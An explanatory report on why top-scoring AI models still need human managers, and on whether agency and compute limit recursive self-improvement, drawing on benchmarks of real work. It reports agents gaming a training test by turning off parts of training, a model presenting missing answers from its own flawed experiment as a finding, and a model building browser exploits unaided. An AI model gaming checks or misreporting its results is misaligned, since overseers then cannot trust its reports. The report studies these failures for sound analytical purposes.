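# Why AI That Excels on Tests Still Needs Human Managers, and Whether Agency and Compute Limit Its Self-Improvement

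## What is the puzzle, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and respond to requests with text, code and step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable ones. In the autumn of 2026, such models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the people who used them for everyday work still chose the tasks, supplied the background and checked the results. This mismatch matters to anyone who wants to hand work to an AI system, and it bears on the older question of how far AI systems could take over building better AI systems.

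### Famous theorems, supervised work

The best-known of the new results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the irregular spacing of the prime numbers with the zeta function, and thought it very likely that all the important zeros of that function lie on a single line. Mathematicians tried to prove this hypothesis for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step of an argument follows from what came before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof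 a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's mathematical library defines it, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof about how fast a computer can in principle multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for grids with n rows. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI's proof puts it at exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI published the upper bound in October, and several mathematicians have since re-proved it in their own ways. The November paper adds the lower bound, an argument that no method can do better,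 and OpenAI reports that it has formalised the exponent in Lean. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, constant factors aside, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 reduces the number of steps from a trillion to a billion. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also lists a Lean-formalised proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

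Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, had already described the mismatch a year earlier, when models were much weaker. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he found it very confusing that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged dramatically behind. In his programming example, a user points out a bug, and the model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever guessed that training by trial and reward might make models too narrowly focused, or that researchers who want good scores at release might, without quite intending to, design training tasks that resemble the tests. Coding models have improved a great deal since that interview. But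 the theorems have made the mismatch harder to explain, because nobody can now attribute the need for supervision to a general inability to solve difficult problems.

### Benchmarks, agents and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Whoever writes it decides in advance what the problem is, what information the solver gets and what counts as a right answer. Much of the new mathematics came out of a similar exercise. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on about 4,000 open research questions, and by late November its collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series. According to the same report, the matrix theorem will not make existing chips faster, because it counts operations in an idealised model of computation. So although language models spend most of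 their computing time multiplying matrices, the theorem does not make them run faster.

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal in steps. To repair a broken program, an agent will read the files, run the program, change a line and run it again, and it may call on other models for help. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up work. An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model can score differently with a different scaffold.

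Compute means computing power, and an AI developer uses it for three things. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves. Experiments are trial runs, usually smaller, that test ideas for building or training models. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own research. For example, 凤凰网 reports that each selected OpenAI result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is inference. All three uses draw on the same chips. An AI system that does AI research needs inference to devise an experiment and write the code, more compute to run the experiment, and often a large training run before anyone benefits from a promising result. Genewein and colleagues think research and generating training data could take a large share of the compute that comes online over the next decade, leaving less for serving models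 to users.

Developers can also get more from the chips they already have by improving algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. According to estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program of 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. They multiply this threefold gain by yearly growth of 1.5 times in computing power per dollar and 2.5 times in spending on hardware. The result is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Of these three factors, AI systems can work most directly on algorithmic efficiency, because improving it takes ideas and experiments but no new factories.

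### The four parts of agency

Agency here means how much people delegate to an AI system. It has four parts: who sets the goal, who chooses the method, who judges the result, and how long the system runs without anyone stepping in. For example, a retailer whose sales have dropped in one region could delegate a little or a lot of the work on that problem to an AI system.

| | Assistance | Delegation | Standing responsibility |
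|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | An analyst asks for weekly sales by product | An analyst asks why sales fell | Managers ask the agent to keep sales healthy; the agent decides that this fall deserves attention |
| Who chooses the method? | The analyst names the data and the calculation | The agent picks the data and the comparisons | The agent, which may also order a survey or change prices |
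| Who judges the result? | The analyst checks the figures | The analyst reads the report and tests the explanation against other evidence | The agent; managers see a summary each quarter |
| How long does it run alone? | Minutes | An afternoon | Months |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This differs from the model's running time, since an agent may need twenty minutes for a job that would take an engineer a day.

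The parts can also change independently, and mathematics in 2026 provides some well-documented cases. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not resolve it, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie where Riemann expected them. The paper on the work names Claude as its author. It credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Claude with the argument and its verification. Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and take responsibility for its communication.

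Alpöge's November proof involved a more expert kind of steering. According to his statement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had a plan for combining two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he guided the effort to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied step after step that he had not foreseen, and he wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the magazine's comparison of months of repeated, expert-guided work on Riemann with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

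Given a single prompt, the model chooses the method and works alone until it has an answer. OpenAI still supplied the questions and selected what to release, and a person or a program still had to judge the output. About 42 percent of the top-level results in the collection have a formal version that a computer can check. For the rest, a reader has to follow the argument, and Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that lacked formal proofs after a sign error turned up. Verification cost is the human time and money spent finding out whether an AI system's work is right. Lean greatly reduces that cost for a theorem, but the retailer's analyst has no such program to check an explanation of falling sales.

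### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic case for machines that improve machines dates from 1965 and comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage, which breaks down into four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every human being in every intellectual activity.
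2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself or anything people could build.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The argument depends on the machine being able to design machines well. Good guarantees this by definition, since his machine surpasses people at everything, including design. Existing models have uneven abilities, so they may excel at other tasks without being able to do this one. Proving a great theorem is little evidence that a model can run a research programme in machine learning, and only evidence from that kind of work can settle whether it can. Good's passage also leaves out how much harder each improvement might be than the last, which growth equations are meant to capture, and the compute needed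 to test a design.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. Within days it could defeat earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. The precedent is impressive but limited, because DeepMind's researchers chose the game and wrote the learning procedure, and the rules of Go determined who had won. AlphaGo Zero became better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs. The article, from around the start of 2026, notes that AI systems still relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes were real progress.

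### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and people who disagree about it are often disagreeing about what the term means. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared definitions in a note on a paper they co-authored, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. All the definitions include some feedback from models' capabilities to the improvement of models. For the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk, Sutskever's interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and the online forum LessWrong, any such feedback is enough. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

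Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in super-exponential growth the doubling time shrinks. If a quantity takes twelve months to double, then six, then three, and so on, the intervals add up to two years, at which point the quantity would in theory be infinite. Genewein and colleagues discuss this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, and point out that frictions in any finite system typically make growth level off long before then. It is unknown where those frictions would set in for AI research.

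Whether RSI has already begun depends on the definition. According to Scientific American, Clark wrote in October 2025 that self-improving AI had not yet arrived, but that AI was already improving parts of its successors with less and less help. That counts as RSI under the broad definition but not under Clark's stricter one. The same is true of using models to prepare training data for their successors, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening.

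The METR researchers avoid RSI as a technical term and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". This report uses RSI broadly, to mean that better AI does more or better AI research, which yields better AI. Self-sustaining acceleration is the stronger claim that progress speeds up as the technology improves, with outside inputs held fixed. Autonomy is a matter of agency and needs separate evidence. Feedback could be very strong at a company where researchers direct thousands of agents and make every important decision themselves, while a system that runs entirely alone might make no progress.

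### Why management and self-improvement belong together

AI research also needs managing. Somebody has to choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers call this skill research judgement, or taste. A model that needs a manager to supply it for a sales analysis may well need one for improving AI. Salvaggio describes an experiment that suggests this, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and failed to change course when an approach had obviously stopped working.

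Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting its methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks includes making AI better at making AI. He is plainly right about part of AI research, since a training run produces a score and anyone can time a program to see whether it is faster. On such problems, a system with enough compute can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, with little need for taste. It is much harder to test whether a research direction deserves a year of effort, or whether a higher score means a more useful model. Trial and error can replace judgement only where results are easy to check and there is enough compute for many failed attempts, and nobody yet knows how much of AI research meets both conditions.

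## How well do the highest-scoring models do real work?

One way to find out how much supervision a model needs is to give it work that people are already paid to do and grade the result as their manager would. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with its own staff's work. The tasks include planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and a model has to gather context and use tools much as an employee would. Epoch grades each task with a rubric that lists the points on which it would judge an employee's version. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

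### Epoch's test on its own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models. None of them met the standard for Epoch's staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

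*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes mistakes that models made in an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In general, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

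Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 percent in that round, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the results if an employee had submitted it. Some rubric points are much easier than others, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model is 65 percent of the way to doing the job. A model can also satisfy most points on each task and still rarely satisfy all of them. Suppose a piece of work has to satisfy ten points, and a model has the same independent chance of satisfying each. At 65 percent per point, it gets all ten right about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent, it does so 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest why a model can improve for a long time before anyone can stop checking its work, and why the change could then come quickly.

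Scores on benchmarks were a poor guide to these results. Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top that index and are roughly tied on it, although they scored 17 points apart on real work. In October, the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on real work, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that Astra is the more capable model, as the index measures capability, at 99 percent. This may be partly because a single number mixes fields in which models have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software, three points behind Fable 5.1. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate how closely the index is related to performance on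 real work, but they do show that an employer could choose the wrong model by looking at the index alone.

Epoch's test covers only one organisation, whose staff decided what counts as good enough. Epoch also removes tasks as models master them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the finding that no model passed any task is partly a result of these removals. But the best agents also failed every task in an earlier attempt, when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* presents that attempt as a model for tests that other workplaces could run.

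### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on the platform Upwork. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a 3D model with renders. Human judges then compare it with the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's version at least as good. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5 percent.

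By mid-2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is about 38 projects, up from 6. Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent.

The agents also had more time and better tools than in 2025. The first ones had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip where necessary and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. The models and the set-up changed together, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. But more time and software cannot explain most of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the developers had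 already extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 4 percent.

The index also gives a rough idea of costs. The original clients paid $600 per project on average, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150. Roughly five out of six attempts fail, so each acceptable project would cost about $950 if Fable 5 always spent the full amount. The true figure is lower, since many projects finish under the limit. It doesn't include the work of checking which projects are acceptable, which can be considerable. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but a client would have to open the 3D model file to discover that the model was a crude, untextured shape.

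The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the checking. It built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of the human judges. On newer models, the AI judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges passed 6.25 and 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company could therefore use such a judge to choose between two models, but not to decide whether a particular delivery is ready for a client.

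### Why another test gives scores above 70 percent

Models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one, the model acts as a firearms training coordinator and has to write a report to the chief of police about buying new rifles. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, but they are not asked to rate either against an absolute standard. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied another 14 percent.

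A third test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its agents have to find what they need among files that include duplicates and other clients' documents. Brand and Burnham compared the three:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the tasks come from? | Completed freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for models | Experts wrote them |
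| What does the agent deliver? | Mostly designs, video, audio and 3D models | Mostly text answers | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides |
| What information does it get? | Only what it needs | Much more than it needs | Only what it needs |
| How long does a person take? | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Who grades the result? | People, against a freelancer's work | An AI model, against a rubric | People, against a professional's work |
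| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Task length does not seem to explain the difference between 4 and 74 percent, though Brand and Burnham give it as one of two reasons. For later results from the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancer had taken, and the models did no worse on the longer ones. Agents finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes but still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. APEX-Agents is further evidence against this explanation, since it has the shortest tasks of the three but not the highest scores.

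Grading and instructions don't explain much either. In both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, people compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the instructions are complete. Brand and Burnham's other reason, that models are weaker with images, sound and video than with text, fits the evidence better. A freelancer who makes a product animation has to operate specialised software and notice when something looks wrong, and agents are still poor at both. The available software may also limit the agents. In one early set-up they worked on Linux, where they couldn't run Photoshop and had to use a less capable substitute.

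Even within GDPval, a model's score depends on which tasks it gets. Mercor, the company that developed APEX-Agents, wrote additional GDPval-style tasks and kept them private. Every model listed on Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard* scored lower on these private tasks than on the public ones. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6 to 62.9 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 85.2 to 57.8. Of the five models at the top of the list, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks, 78.6 percent, and the highest on the private ones, 65.3 percent. Mercor's tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on material close to the public tasks. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are not enough.

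Office work can also produce very low scores when the task includes finding the relevant material. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Briefcase from projects that would take weeks, with thousands of source files such as chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 scored highest but met every criterion on just 3 percent of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. As the arithmetic above illustrates, requiring models to meet every criterion explains some of the difference from GDPval. It does less to explain the results on those 31 tasks, where all the models would have failed even if they had needed to meet only half the criteria.

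Whether a model is ready for a job also depends on how good the work has to be. MIT researchers graded AI output on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that someone could use the work without editing it. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that models reached a 7 on about 65 percent of tasks in late 2025, but that their chance of a 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50 percent, however much time they had to complete the task. A 7 may be enough for an internal summary, but a firm that sells its work in competition with others may need better.

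### Code that passes its tests

Agents have had the most practice with software, and automated tests make much of it easy to check. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

In March 2026, METR reported a study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would merge them, that is, accept them into the main code. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure accounts for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, which METR measured by also having them review human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. They also had only one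 attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. The results are therefore little evidence of what an agent could achieve with a reviewer's help, but they do show that reviewers still have much to do after a patch passes the tests.

METR had tested a year earlier whether AI saves time once people have done that reviewing. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent. The slowdown is now a historical result, since it concerns the tools of early 2025 and developers working on familiar code. The developers' misjudgment has more lasting relevance, because many claims about productivity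 rely on what users say.

METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, suggested a speed-up instead. Developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. The larger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they thought AI would help most. METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than it had measured and that it needed a different study design. Random assignment gives the most trustworthy evidence of a speed-up, but it requires participants who are willing to work without the tool.

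### Which work the tests leave out

All of these studies deal with work that somebody has managed to turn into a test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the economy such tests cover. It compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into their activities. A language model matched a sample of about 10,000 tasks to occupations and skills. On 90 examples, its matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90 percent of the time.

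The benchmarks are heavily concentrated on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6 percent of American jobs. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the total includes cooks, drivers and other people whose work a software agent couldn't do anyway. But the pattern persists in occupations where most of the work happens on a computer:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
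|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many benchmark tasks involve getting information or working with computers, but very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues think convenience is the main reason, since researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

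They also measured how complicated a task agents can handle. First they divided the record of each agent's work into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts on a slide, and counted the steps to get a complexity level k. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate at that level and H is the success rate that a user requires, then

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H.

Someone who can tolerate one failure in five would set H at 80 percent to see how large a task to delegate. If implementing a whole learning algorithm is too complex, the user can give the agent one part at a time. In software engineering, where agents did comparatively well, success still fell sharply as the number of steps grew. In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, longer projects were no harder. This may be because a freelancer may spend many hours on a few laborious steps, and because the index contains much less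 programming. The step count also ignores how much the steps depend on one another, and when a language model compared tasks from neighbouring levels, it agreed only 82.6 percent of the time that the higher-level task was more complex.

The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, software engineering and recursive self-improvement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, because AI's effects are very uneven and much ordinary work cannot justify the price of the best models. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where the models matter most. This approach is more reasonable for tracking the frontier than for estimating how many jobs could change. The choice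 of fields also affects the rankings. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite doing poorly in software engineering, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

Even tests based on real jobs tend to leave out the messiest ones. Upwork's own study used 322 jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had accepted. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* explains that Upwork kept only fixed-price contracts with a clearly defined scope and a single delivery, and excluded complex and open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval all give the agent one set of instructions and grade one set of results. In most offices, people find out what a client or manager wants by asking, showing a draft and asking again. A high score on these tests would mean that agents can do a job that someone has already defined, and defining jobs is a large part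 of what managers do.

### Work that models already complete alone

Some recent results are much more favourable to AI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he concludes that it is "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, gave no further feedback, and received a video that he considers equal to a human expert's work. He still finds important gaps, though they are no longer simple errors. His definition also deliberately leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. This is one experienced user's judgement, not a controlled comparison, but it makes it harder to argue that models lack creativity or can only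 do routine work.

A security experiment at Epoch offers firmer evidence. Software companies often publish the fix for a flaw before every user has installed it, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, did this for six recent versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it needed no human input. Epoch could not get the same result with Chrome. Building such an attack previously took considerable time and expertise, and GLM 5.3 was not among the strongest models available.

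In both the Firefox attacks and the charts that Epoch now partly automates, people had decided what they wanted before the model began, the necessary material was at hand, and failure was easy to recognise. An attack failed if the page did not read the file, and an Epoch employee can judge a basic chart at a glance. Mollick left almost everything about his video open, but he had no client's brief to meet and no later work depended on the video, so he could accept whatever impressed him. The failure of Epoch's pilot experiment was harder to catch because the experiment produced a complete set of results and a plausible finding. Someone had to examine the set-up to discover that the finding was false.

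## Why do test scores overstate usefulness?

The writer of a benchmark has already defined the problem and the right answer, which is often the hard part of ordinary work. This partly explains Hong's finding that top-ranked models could not meet Epoch's standard for its own staff. Scores also overstate usefulness because of how developers train models, what the tests count, and how errors compound over long tasks.

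### Complete instructions and checkable answers

METR runs one of the most closely watched tests of AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and no other knowledge of the project, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

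Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is also scored automatically but gives the model no instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal of unfamiliar, game-like environments by trial and error. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent. Its successor, Opus 5, took the lead on 24 July 2026 with 30.2 percent and solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, attributes the jump to better logical reasoning, which helps the model explore and plan.

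Opus 4.8 could do useful work when it had a clear target, so its low score suggests that working out what to aim for is a partly separate ability. The jump to 30.2 percent shows that developers can improve this ability quickly, but how much that helps in an office is less clear. Each game has a fixed goal that a player can find by exploring, while a manager's vague request may have no definite meaning until the manager has discussed it with whoever is doing the work.

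Few tests score that kind of conversation. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 benchmarks of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by pointing out assumptions and doubts. Of the four benchmarks built around interaction, only Rifts gave full weight to clarifying an incomplete request. The audit examined what the benchmarks measure, not how models perform, so it doesn't show how badly models would do if tested on these skills.

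METR has started to include tasks that need judgement. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Training towards the test

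Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Every attempt has to be graded, which a computer can do easily for a program or a calculation. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to train on. A developer would probably improve its models' benchmark scores faster than their usefulness for other work, even if it never looked at a benchmark.

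Developers can also train on material close to a particular test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models could handle tasks of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 samples. Each sample was worth about seven percentage points of the success rate in that range. The topics were public, so a company could have trained on similar problems, perhaps without intending to influence the result. This made the test vulnerable, but it doesn't show that any company took advantage. Models' lower scores on Mercor's private versions of GDPval tasks are more direct evidence of such training, although those tasks may be harder.

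Practice on test-like problems is legitimate, and some of what a model learns will carry over. A customer who wants an agent to fix bugs benefits from the bugs it fixed in training. But the customer would be wrong to treat the same score as evidence about other work, such as planning a product, because the model has had no comparable practice at it.

### Scores in place of outcomes

A benchmark may also measure something other than what people want. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reviews 28 documented uses of AI in fields such as education, healthcare and software engineering. One was the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of patients. Another health system used the cost of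 patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were, so it enrolled too few Black patients.

These were not language models, but the same substitution can occur in coding benchmarks. They usually count programs that pass tests, and a program can pass while leaving its users open to attack. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research on the coding assistant Copilot in which about 40 percent of the generated solutions had security vulnerabilities. The research used an early version of Copilot, so the rate is weak evidence about current models, but a test that checks only whether a program works would still miss these vulnerabilities.

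A test score is an imperfect measure of usefulness, and it becomes a worse one when people optimise for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. There are usually several ways to raise a score, and some of them don't improve the outcome it is meant to measure. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents tried shortcuts such as turning off parts of the training just before the end. This produced a good test result but would have been useless in practice.

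Mondal and Bhardwaj collected failures, so their cases show how scores can mislead but not how often. They propose measuring utility instead, as the change in what a person can achieve:

utility = capability after using the AI system − capability before

Capability here includes the quality of decisions and what people remember later without help. Measuring it takes months and needs a comparison group, which helps explain why benchmarks are more common.

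### Good averages with costly exceptions

Even a score that measures the right thing can combine tasks of very different difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI, working on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. A researcher who knew only the average would trust the agents too little with training-run checks and too much with complex inference coding.

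An average success rate also counts every failure as equally bad. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 99 percent of them right. It saves the company $5 on each of the 990 correct ones but wrongly pays out $1,000 on each of the other 10. The company saves $4,950 and loses $10,000. A test on 100 such requests would probably not have shown the scale of the loss, and the agent would have had a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes on it.

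### Small error rates over long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. It would need to get 99.3 percent of steps right to succeed half the time, and 99.99 percent to succeed 99 times out of 100. But agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, especially in programming, where an error often stops the program from running. The calculation is more realistic for mistakes that produce no visible sign, such as the low output limit that spoiled Epoch's pilot experiment.

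METR's time horizon describes how success changes with the length of a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times in which people successfully completed them. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

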